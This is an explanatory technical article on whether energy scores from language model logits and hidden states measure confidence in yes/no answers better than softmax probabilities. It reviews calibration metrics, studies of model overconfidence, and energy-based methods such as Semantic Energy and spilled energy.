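# Energy scores from hidden states as a measure of confidence in language models' yes/no answers

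## What does it mean for a model to be confident in a yes or a no?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs interact or whether a contract allows early termination, it returns a "yes" or a "no" along with a probability for that word. Developers would like to use this probability as a measure of confidence, accepting the answer when it is high and referring the question to a person when it is low. But the probability is often high for wrong answers too. One proposed substitute is the energy score, a number that retains information about the overall size of the model's raw outputs, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities.

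### From a question to a probability

Take the question "Is a tomato a fruit?", with an instruction to answer yes or no. The model first splits the text into tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which runs from about 50,000 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 to more than 250,000 in the multilingual model BLOOM. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 of them in many of the small open models that researchers study. At each position, a layer computes a correction from the vector there and the vectors before it, and adds that correction to what was there already:

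hidden state after layer ℓ+1 = hidden state after layer ℓ + correction from layer ℓ+1

A hidden state is the model's vector for one token after a given layer. For a yes/no answer, the relevant hidden state is the one at the last position of the prompt, because the model computes its next token from there.

After the final layer the model normalises this hidden state and multiplies it by the vocabulary head, a matrix that turns one vector into one raw score per token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

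p(yes) = exp(logit of "yes") / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

A model's answer probability is the final-layer softmax probability of the answer it gives. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 14, "no" has a logit of 12, and all other tokens have negligible probability. If the model answers "yes", its answer probability is 0.88. Logits of 4 and 2 would also give 0.88, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

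To measure a model's confidence in a yes or a no, researchers must decide which tokens count as the answer. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are separate tokens, and the probability may spread over all of them. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, measured this effect on multiple-choice exam questions. With Jais, a model built for Arabic, the Latin option letters held only 0.497 of the probability on a sample of 50 Arabic questions. Adding the Arabic spellings of the same letters raised the share to 0.926. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share on the option letters ranged from 0.263 to 1.000 depending on how the prompt ended. Many studies rescale the probabilities of the answer tokens to sum to one, which hides how much probability fell on other tokens. For example, a "yes" at 0.20 and a "no" at 0.05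 become 0.80 and 0.20.

### Reading a layer before the last

Every layer adds to the same vector, so the vocabulary head can be applied after any layer. For example, one can take the hidden state after layer 15, normalise it, and apply the vocabulary head to read off logits as if the model ended there. This method, called the logit lens, dates from 2020. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) used it on models judging whether a news article was real or fake. The answer appeared only around layer 22 of 32, and in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word unrelated to either option. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. It proposed the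 tuned lens, which first passes the hidden state through a small trained correction for its layer.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used that corrected lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to track the predictions of four open models across layers, on tasks with a fixed set of options. The valid options reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers, and the choice between them came in the second half. For one model, on a sentiment task with only the labels "positive" and "negative", "positive" stayed on top until the last layer on average. A "yes" at an intermediate layer may therefore be a default that later layers have yet to overturn, and a high probability at that layer need not reflect any evidence about the question.

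### Scoring confidence

If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, it is overconfident by 0.15, the difference between its confidence and its accuracy. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 95 of every 100 answers assigned a probability of 0.95 are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends this to answers with differing confidence. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues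 (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, explain, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when p is the true probability of being right. (Some papers sum the squares over all the options, which for a yes/no question doubles the figure.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties given half credit. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

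The table applies all three measures to the same 100 answers, 80 of them right, under four sets of confidence scores.

| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every answer | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for 50 answers (48 right), 0.91 for the other 50 (32 right) | 0.15 | 0.171 | 0.75 |
| The same two groups, rescaled to 0.96 and 0.64 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.75 |

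Rescaling the scores removes all of the calibration error but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for finding errors, as the second row shows. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out this degenerate case. The converse matters more for energy scores, which can take any value and are not probabilities, but may still rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC can be computed from them directly, while ECE and the Brier score require converting them into probabilities first.

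The usual way to convert logits into probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides all of them by one constant, fitted on questions with known answers, before applying softmax. It works well for lowering ECE. Before scaling, Mariya's Qwen model put more than 0.99 on its chosen option for 68.9% of the English exam questions and got only 65.6% of those right. A temperature of 8.7 cut its ECE from 0.388 to 0.068. Jais on the Arabic questions ended up with an even lower ECE, 0.042, but its AUROC was 0.579, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Scaling had pushed nearly all its confidence down towards its low accuracy, so the confidence matched the accuracy overall but barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) notes that for yes/no answers, temperature scaling cannot change how the answers rank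 by confidence.

### What is special about two answers

If half the correct answers are "yes", guessing is right half the time. Rescaling the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one gives the chosen answer a probability of at least 0.5, so 0.55 indicates very little confidence. Lucky guesses also limit AUROC. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly because it has the information to answer 60 and guesses on the other 40. A score that perfectly separated those two groups would still reach an AUROC of only 0.875, because it would not separate the 20 correct guesses from the 20 wrong ones. With four options and the same accuracy, there are fewer lucky guesses and the maximum is about 0.96.

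Real test sets are seldom balanced. In the three that Sun and colleagues used, 62% to 66% of the items were in the positive class. On one of them, the yes/no dataset BoolQ, GPT-5-nano gave nearly constant confidence and scored 62.3%, about the same as answering "yes" every time.

A model's bias towards one answer can look like confidence. Suppose a model adds 2 to the logit of "yes" whatever the question. With no evidence, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. Evidence that adds another 3 to the logit of "yes" raises that probability to 0.99, but equally strong evidence for "no" gives "no" a probability of only 0.73. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept the "yes" that has no evidence behind it and reject the "no" that does.

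Many models lean towards one answer, though which answer varies. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) put 14,320 yes/no prompts to 29 models, asking for instance whether someone who is probably coming to a party might be there. They measured accuracy separately on items where "yes" was correct and items where "no" was correct, and scored each model by the lower of the two, so a model that always gives the same answer gets zero. Only 9 of the 29 beat chance. Some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered English, German and Polish, found a lean towards "no", while other researchers have measured a lean towards "yes" in models that answer questions about images. Results should therefore be reported separately for the two answers.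 Confidence in the answer should also be kept apart from the probability of "yes", since a model that answers "no" with 0.95 confidence gives "yes" a probability of 0.05. Sun and colleagues argue that confusing the two has made some models' confidence look worse than it is.

Yes/no answers are also unusual in that a single token carries the whole answer. This removes the need to combine probabilities over a sentence, but it makes the measurement sensitive to the text just before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took short answers that five open models had already given and changed only the prompt in front of them. The answers' mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of these were not yes/no answers, but a single-token answer probability comes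 from the same kind of readout. A comparison between energy and answer probability should therefore take both from the same prompt.

### How overconfident models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026), a preregistered study, is the broadest recent measurement of confidence on yes/no questions. The researchers gave 11 models the BoolQ questions without the supporting passages. Each model had to reason briefly, answer, and state the probability that its answer was correct. The comparison covers the 2,503 of 3,270 questions that remained after cleaning.

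| Model | Right (%) | Mean stated confidence (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3 | 86.0 | +16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 99.3 | +14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 99.4 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83.1 | 95.6 | +12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.6 | 90.6 | +12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 78.2 | 89.8 | +11.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5 | 95.6 | +11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.9 | 92.9 | +10.0 |
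| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 93.3 | +8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3 | 92.0 | +7.7 |
| o3 | 86.1 | 82.6 | −3.5 |

Ten of the eleven models were overconfident. Their ECE values nearly equal the differences in the last column, so almost all of their calibration error was overconfidence. The gap depends on how hard the questions are, though. On an easier set of science questions, almost all the same models were underconfident, because their stated confidence changed less than their accuracy as difficulty changed.

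The models wrote out these probabilities, which are not the same as answer probabilities. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, and the token probabilities tended to be even higher. They put little weight on this, with good reason, because once a model has written "therefore the answer is" and the answer, it is nearly certain to repeat that answer whether or not the reasoning was sound. The same problem arises when someone reads a hidden state after a model has reasoned its way to a verdict.

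The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated except when the evidence was buried. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used a harder test, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, and it settled 10.3% of the problems. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, so its ranking of the problems was somewhat informative even though the probabilities were much too high.

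Part of the overconfidence comes from the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after this training. On MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, the ECE of the answer probabilities averaged about 0.06 before the training and 0.22 after it with the chat format added. Accuracy rose by only about five points.

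They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. They showed each model a question with a candidate answer, placed either in the assistant's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options, so the "own" answers included ones the model would never have chosen. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by 16 points when they measured it by the probability of the token "true", by 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and by 27 points when it picked a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. The probability of "true" is the measure closest to a yes/no answer probability, and it shifted least, but 16 points is still more than the overconfidence of all but one of the models in the BoolQ table.

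## What does an energy score measure that a probability does not?

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For logits z_v, one for each token v, it is

E = −log Σ exp(z_v)

with the natural logarithm. This is the logarithm of the softmax denominator with its sign changed, so larger logits give lower energy. Researchers usually read lower energy as higher confidence.

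### What the score depends on

Suppose a model gives "yes" a logit of 12 and "no" a logit of 10 on one question, and logits of 4 and 2 on another. If we sum over only these two answers, both questions get the same probability of "yes" but very different energies, as the first two rows of the table show.

| Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | P(yes) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0.88 | −12.13 |
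| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | −4.13 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.12 | −12.13 |
| 11.44 | 11.44 | 0.50 | −12.13 |

In the third row the two logits are swapped, so the model now answers "no", but the energy is unchanged. In the last row the model has no preference, and the energy is still −12.13. Energy therefore does not indicate whether "yes" or "no" is right. At best it indicates how much to trust whichever answer the model gives.

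Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how energy and probability are related:

log p(answer) = z_answer − log Σ exp(z_v) = z_answer + E

The log-probability is 12 − 12.13 = −0.13 on the first question and 4 − 4.13 = −0.13 on the second. The first question's lower energy cancels its higher logit, so both answers have a probability of 0.88.

Some papers add a temperature T, which gives E = −T log Σ exp(z_v/T). As T approaches zero, E approaches the negative of the largest logit. Even at T = 1, −E is close to the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, where K is the number of tokens in the sum. If the sum includes only "yes" and "no", log K is about 0.69, so −E is roughly the larger of the two logits.

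For two answers one can separate what energy shares with the probability from what it adds. Let m be the midpoint of the two logits and d the gap between them. Then

E = −m − log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2))

The second term depends only on the gap, and so does the probability of the chosen answer once the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are rescaled to sum to one. Any information that energy adds to that probability must therefore come from m, the midpoint of the two logits. For yes/no answers, energy adds useful information only if m helps predict whether the answer is correct.

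### Which tokens to sum over

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so there are two natural energies for a yes/no question. Full-vocabulary energy, E_full, sums over all tokens. Two-answer energy, E_two, sums over the tokens for "yes" and "no" only. Since exp(−E) is simply the sum inside the logarithm, dividing one sum by the other gives the share of probability on the two answers:

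exp(E_full − E_two) = p(yes) + p(no)

The difference between the two energies is therefore something that softmax already provides.

The choice between two-answer energy and full-vocabulary energy matters when the model puts little probability on either answer. Suppose the answers have logits of 4 and 2, and the other 50,000 tokens each have a logit of −5. Each of those tokens has negligible probability, but together they have more than the answers. The two-answer energy is −4.13, the full-vocabulary energy is −5.99, and the total probability on "yes" and "no" is exp(−5.99 + 4.13), or about 0.16. Lower energy would normally count as greater confidence, but here the full-vocabulary energy is lower because most of the probability went to tokens that do not answer the question. With answer logits of 12 and 10, the same 50,000 tokens have little effect, and the two energies agree to within 0.002.

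### From physics to classifiers

In statistical physics, a system at a fixed temperature is more likely to be in a state of low energy than in one of high energy. Machine learning took over this idea in the 1980s with Boltzmann machines, networks whose units have a joint energy. An energy-based model assigns a number E(x) to every possible input x and turns it into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

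Here Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. Nobody can compute it for images or texts, but comparing two inputs does not require it because Z is the same for both.

In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues pointed out that the logits of an ordinary classifier can define an energy-based model. They treated exp(logit of class y)/Z as the joint probability of the input and the class. Summing over the classes gives a density for the input alone, with E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_y), the energy score defined above. Dividing the joint probability by this density cancels Z and gives the usual softmax. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) later applied the derivation to text classifiers.

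Grathwohl and colleagues did not expect an ordinary classifier's energy to be a good density as it stood. They trained a new network, which they called JEM, both to classify images and to give its training images high density. The second part required generating artificial images during training and raising the energy there, a slow and sometimes unstable procedure. The resulting density was a mediocre detector of unfamiliar images. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, JEM's density separated those photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.67. The highest softmax probability from the same network reached 0.89. (In this use, AUROC is the chance that a familiar input scores above an unfamiliar one.)

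### Energy as a sign of familiarity

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) computed energy from ordinary classifiers, without the special training used in earlier work, to detect inputs unlike the training data. Most of the case for energy scores comes from this use. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph like those in its training data and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

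They explained that training on a labelled example raises the logit of the correct class. Energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit, so familiar inputs should have lower energy. The log of the top probability is the largest logit plus the energy. If familiar inputs have higher logits and lower energies, the two trends partly cancel in the sum, and the probability loses information that energy retains.

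Their tests used six sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar photographs passed, 51% of unfamiliar images also passed when the score was the top probability, and 33% when it was energy. The improvement was much smaller over all thresholds, with the average AUROC rising from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell on two of the six sets, from 0.885 to 0.852 on textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average rose from 0.755 to 0.796. Raising the temperature above 1 made energy less useful, so later work often leaves it at 1.

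*E-LANG* (2022) applied the score to language models, using it to route inputs between a small, fast model and a larger one. It relied on the same argument that energy, unlike softmax, follows the density of the inputs. Later methods such as Semantic Energy and spilled energy adapt the score to generated text.

A recent application of energy scores is conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, say 99% of the time. It gives each label a misfit score for how badly it fits the input, then keeps the labels that score below a threshold set from examples with known answers. The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble those examples. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, multiplied every label's misfit score by a factor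 that grows as energy falls, which is equivalent to using a stricter threshold for low-energy inputs and a looser one for high-energy inputs. The guarantee still holds with this change.

They motivate the change with two CIFAR-100 images. The classifier gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for the first image and 0.998 for the second, but the second label was wrong, and the true one ranked 27th. The energy was −32.49 for the first image and −14.08 for the second. Over a whole test set, the benefit was smaller and depended on the rule for measuring misfit. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, energy reduced the average set at 99% coverage from 39.1 labels to 32.9 under the APS rule, but at 90% coverage it increased the average slightly, from 1.60 labels to 1.66. Under a simpler rule that uses only each label's softmax probability, energy reduced the average at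 99% coverage from 14.8 labels to 13.9.

The breakdown by difficulty is more relevant to overconfidence. Under APS at 99% coverage, energy shrank the sets for correctly classified images from 39.1 labels to 32.3. For images whose true label ranked between 11th and 100th, the sets grew only from 37.5 labels to 37.8, and 24% of them missed the true label with or without energy. Energy mostly removed unneeded labels from easy images and did little to distinguish hard ones. It had a larger effect on unfamiliar images. When the CIFAR-100 classifier was given photographs of places, energy enlarged its APS sets at the 90% setting from 6.2 labels to 86.8, though under two other rules the sets grew only from under 4 to about 5.5.

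A yes/no question leaves much less room for this kind of adjustment. The only non-empty sets are "yes", "no" and both, and returning both means declining to answer.

### Adding a constant to every logit

The main objection to reading energy as confidence follows from the formula. Add a constant c to every logit for a question. The probabilities do not change, but the energy does:

E(z + c) = E(z) − c

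Ordinary training minimises −log p(correct answer), which depends only on the probabilities, so the training loss does not change either. The constant can also differ from one question to the next. So for any trained model and any ordering of the questions, there is another model with the same probabilities and loss whose energies rank the questions in that order, and training does not favour one model over the other.

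Grathwohl and colleagues describe this property as an extra degree of freedom in the logits. They used that freedom to model the density of the inputs, which required additional training. Liu and colleagues removed that training, so the overall level of their logits is whatever ordinary training happens to produce.

Their argument that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs does not solve this problem. Suppose there are two answers and training can adjust the logits for each input independently. If the correct answer has probability p, one training step raises its logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p and lowers the other logit by the same amount. The gap d widens and the midpoint m does not change. Energy does fall on examples that the model already gets right, but only because the gap widens, which the probability also reflects. With more than two options, the mean of all the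 logits likewise stays the same. In a real network, one set of weights produces the logits for every input, so a step can move the midpoint as a side effect, but moving the midpoint does not itself lower the loss.

The link between energy and probability density does not show that energy measures how familiar an input is to a model. Liu and colleagues call energy provably aligned with the density of the inputs, and Akhavan Attar and colleagues give a proof that it measures a model's uncertainty about an input. But the density in that proof is defined from the energy itself, so the result follows by substitution. As Grathwohl and colleagues note, any function that returns a single number for each input can serve as an energy. The same proof would therefore apply to the average brightness of an image, which does not measure familiarity.

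*Softmax is Not Enough* also claims, in a second theorem, that energy rises on average with the difficulty of the input. The proof goes from the observation that good classifiers are more confident when they are right to the conclusion that their largest logit must be higher when they are right. This does not follow in general, because a higher largest logit can come with a lower probability. For example, logits of 12 and 11 give a probability of 0.73, while logits of 4 and 0 give 0.98. The theorem may describe what usually happens in trained networks, but showing this requires evidence about logits, and the proof only has a premise about probabilities.

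The model from the previous section that always adds 2 to the logit of "yes" illustrates the objection. With no evidence, its logits are 2 and 0 and its two-answer energy is −2.13. Now suppose there is good evidence for "no", worth 3 units. If this evidence raises the logit of "no", the logits become 2 and 3 and the energy drops to −3.31. Energy then correctly ranks the supported "no" above the unsupported "yes", while the probabilities, 0.73 and 0.88, rank them the wrong way round. But the evidence could equally well lower the logit of "yes". The logits are then −1 and 0, the probability of "no" is still 0.73, and the energy is −0.31, which indicates the least confidence of the three. Training cannot distinguish between these two networks, so it does not determine whether energy will correct the probabilities' ranking error or make it worse.

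In the NeurIPS reviews of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), one reviewer doubted that a network's unnormalised energies could be compared before and after further training. Another asked why an ordinary classifier's energy should do so much better than JEM's density, when the two scores differ only by the constant log Z, which cannot affect a ranking. On house numbers, the ordinary classifier's energy reached an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.67 for JEM. The two networks were not identical, which confounds the comparison. Still, the density explanation does not easily account for the lower score of JEM, which was trained to make its energy a density.

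A direct remedy is to train the energy level. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues did this by adding a penalty whenever a familiar image had too high an energy or an image from a separate collection of outliers had too low an energy. The share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar fell from 33% to 3%. This method requires extra training and outliers, whereas energy scores are appealing for existing language models because they need neither.

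### Whether the level is informative anyway

The level of the logits may still carry information, because the objection proves only that it need not. Training starts from small random weights and often penalizes large ones, so it does not choose at random among all the networks with the same loss. Familiar inputs may activate learned features more strongly, which would increase the size of the hidden state and with it the logits. The results of Liu and colleagues are evidence for some regularity of this kind in image classifiers, since an arbitrary level would not have reduced by a third the share of unfamiliar images that passed.

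Akhavan Attar and colleagues also prefer energy because softmax saturates. Once a probability is near 1, raising the largest logit further hardly changes it, while energy falls by almost as much as the logit rises. This matters for a method that multiplies by the score, as theirs does, but much less for ranking answers. With two options, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 correspond to logit gaps of 4.6 and 9.2, and sorting by probability gives the same order as sorting by gap. Saturation therefore doesn't affect AUROC unless the software rounds both probabilities to 1.

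To show that the level helps with yes/no answers, an experiment would need to find that right answers have lower energy than wrong answers with nearly the same probability. A higher AUROC for energy alone would be some evidence, but a score that combines energy with probability and beats probability alone on new questions would be stronger evidence. Here too, the results should be separate for "yes" and "no", because a model's habitual lean toward one answer shifts the energies as well as the probabilities.

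A useful control is to subtract each question's mean logit from all of its logits before computing energy, which removes any constant they share. For two answers whose logits differ by d, this leaves −log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)), which ranks answers exactly as the rescaled probability does, so two-answer energy loses any advantage it had over that probability. For the full vocabulary, the control would show how much of the signal came from the shared level and how much from the spread of probability over other tokens.

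*TriScore* (2026), a method for image classifiers, makes a narrower correction. Some classes get larger logits whatever the input, so it subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing energy. Akhavan Attar and colleagues observed the same effect when they trained on unbalanced data, where images from rare classes had higher energies. Applied to yes/no answers, the correction would remove a constant lean towards "yes", but not an offset that varies between questions.

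### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not measure correctness. A model may confidently give a wrong answer to a familiar question because a popular misconception appeared thousands of times in its training data. It may also answer correctly when told that all blickets are red and asked whether a particular blicket is red, even if it has never seen the word "blicket" before. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which established the top softmax probability as the standard baseline, tested separately for wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. Much of the later work on energy reports only the test for unfamiliar inputs.

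Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores computed from logits, including energy, confuse uncertainty about which label is right with uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate the two. Conversely, a photograph that shows two objects is hard to label even if it resembles the training data. Across the 14 ImageNet-trained image models they tested, logit-based scores accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

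They also tested BART, a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector using the scores accepted more than 95% and 92% of the unfamiliar items from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI respectively. Random scores would have led it to accept 95%. But SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, and BART may well have answered many of its items correctly. Someone who wants to know which answers to trust would want the detector to accept those items, even though they are unfamiliar.

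Knowing the true density of the training data wouldn't be enough to identify unfamiliar inputs either. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with the same spread. An input at −3 has a very low density among the familiar data, so a density score would flag it as unfamiliar, although it is far more likely to be familiar. Telling the two apart depends on the ratio of their densities, and that ratio depends on what the unfamiliar data look like.

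*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) gives the most direct comparison of the two tasks. For an image classifier that got 19% of familiar images wrong, energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the top softmax probability's 0.91. But energy was much worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar images, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.90 for the top probability.

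## How well do energy scores from the final layer detect wrong answers?

Final-layer energy separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the answer probability does, though either can be much better depending on the model and task. On tasks with two possible answers, the best-known variant of final-layer energy performs close to chance. An energy score from an intermediate layer therefore needs to beat both the answer probability and the final-layer energy from the same prompt. Beating only the final-layer energy would show that an earlier layer is a better place to measure energy, but not that energy is worth measuring.

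Researchers who apply energy to text often change the formula, and papers use "energy" for at least three quantities: the full-vocabulary energy, the negated logit of one chosen token, and the difference between two energies. Computing energy requires the logits, so the evidence comes from open models, all with at most 21 billion parameters.

### Semantic Energy

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on semantic entropy, an established method for detecting answers that a model has made up. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, so that "Rome" and "It is Rome" count as one answer. The score is the entropy of the groups' probabilities, −Σ p(group) log p(group). It is high when the samples disagree and zero when they all fall into one group.

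A semantic entropy of zero should indicate a reliable answer, but models often repeat the same mistake. On a set of Chinese factual questions, Qwen3-8B was wrong about 44% of the time when all its samples agreed. Semantic entropy is zero for both these errors and the correct answers in that group, so it can't be used to separate them.

Semantic Energy keeps the sampling and the grouping but replaces probabilities with logits. Each token in an answer has an energy equal to its own logit with the sign changed, and the average over the tokens is the energy of the answer. To get the energy of a group, one adds up the energies of its answers and divides by the total number of samples. Suppose five answers have energies of −20, −19, −18, −17 and −16. If only the first three mean the same thing, their group has an energy of −57/5 = −11.4. If all five agree, the group's energy is −90/5 = −18. Lower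 energy counts as higher confidence, so both agreement and large logits improve the score. (This works only if the logits are positive. With negative logits, a larger group would have a higher energy.)

Semantic Energy uses the ordinary final logits, just before softmax, which its abstract calls the "logits of penultimate layer". Its results are therefore not evidence about intermediate layers.

The argument for using logits depends on an assumption about the normaliser, the sum in the denominator of softmax. Ma and colleagues distinguish the sum over the model's own vocabulary from a sum over every token that could come next in the real world, which nobody can compute. They assume that this second sum is constant, which would make a token's logit equal to the logarithm of its real-world probability plus a constant. Their only justification for the assumption is simplicity, and it is hard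 to see how anyone could test it.

As the previous section showed, a token's logit is its log-probability minus the full-vocabulary energy. If the sum over the model's own vocabulary were constant too, that energy would be constant, and logits would rank answers exactly as log-probabilities do. Any advantage of Semantic Energy over log-probability must therefore come from variation in the full-vocabulary energy. Ordinary training does not fix the level of this energy, a problem Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. They attribute any resemblance between logits and energies to network initialisation and regularisation during training.

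Semantic Energy detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy, the only baseline tested, on both the Chinese questions and TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.716 with semantic entropy to 0.761 with Semantic Energy on the Chinese questions, and from 0.696 to 0.748 on TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, it rose from 0.774 to 0.802 and from 0.751 to 0.810. On questions where all the sampled answers agreed, semantic entropy necessarily has an AUROC of 0.5, while Semantic Energy's was between 0.589 and 0.667.

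These results show that a model's outputs contain information about errors that agreement between samples misses, but not that this information is in the level of the logits. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens also varies among questions on which all the samples agree, and it might have detected errors just as well. Without that baseline, the gain over semantic entropy is weak evidence that energy scores improve on answer probability.

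Sampling adds almost nothing for a direct yes/no answer, because every sample comes from the same prompt and logits and differs only in the random draw. With many samples, the share of "yes" answers approaches p(yes), and semantic entropy ranks questions in the same order as the answer probability. The energy of the "yes" group approaches −p(yes) × (logit of "yes"), which can be computed from a single run of the model. If the logits of "yes" and "no" are 12 and 10, this energy is −0.88 × 12, or about −10.6. If they are 4 and 2, it is about −3.5, although p(yes) is the same. Sampling helps only when the model reasons before it answers, because different samples can then follow different reasoning.

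### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, use the fact that a model writing a text computes a new set of logits at every token. They start from the reading of a classifier as an energy-based model that Grathwohl and colleagues proposed and apply it to each step. By the rules of probability,

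p(next token | text so far) = p(text so far + next token) / p(text so far)

The model computes the left-hand side with softmax:

p(next token | text so far) = exp(logit of next token) / Σ exp(all logits)

Minut and colleagues match the two fractions part by part. The logit of the chosen token then stands for the text including that token, and the sum in the denominator stands for the text before it. One step later, the text so far includes the chosen token, so the new denominator stands for the same text as the earlier logit. The model has now produced two values for one quantity, which should be equal. Their difference is the spilled energy:

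spill = (logit of the chosen token) − log Σ exp(logits at the next step)

Suppose a model answers "yes" with a logit of 12. With "yes" added to the text, the model computes logits for the next token, and the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is 15. The spill is 12 − 15 = −3. The two sides of the paper's equation for spill give this difference opposite signs, so users of the score need to check on questions with known answers whether high or low values indicate wrong answers. The paper's second score, marginalized energy, is the full-vocabulary energy at a single step.

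Minut and colleagues treat a large spill as a sign of an error, but a model can have no spill and still make errors. Replacing each logit in any model with the log-probability of the whole text up to and including that token makes every spill exactly zero. The probabilities of the next token stay the same, so the model gives the same answers, including the wrong ones. Whether the spill detects errors therefore depends on how trained networks happen to behave, as it does with plain energy.

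The spill can also be written in terms of the answer probability:

spill = log p(answer) − E_before + E_after

Here E_before is the full-vocabulary energy when the model chooses the answer token, and E_after is the energy one step later. The spill therefore combines the answer probability with the change in energy between these two neighbouring positions. One advantage over plain energy is that a constant added to all the logits at both positions cancels out, though a constant added at only one position does not.

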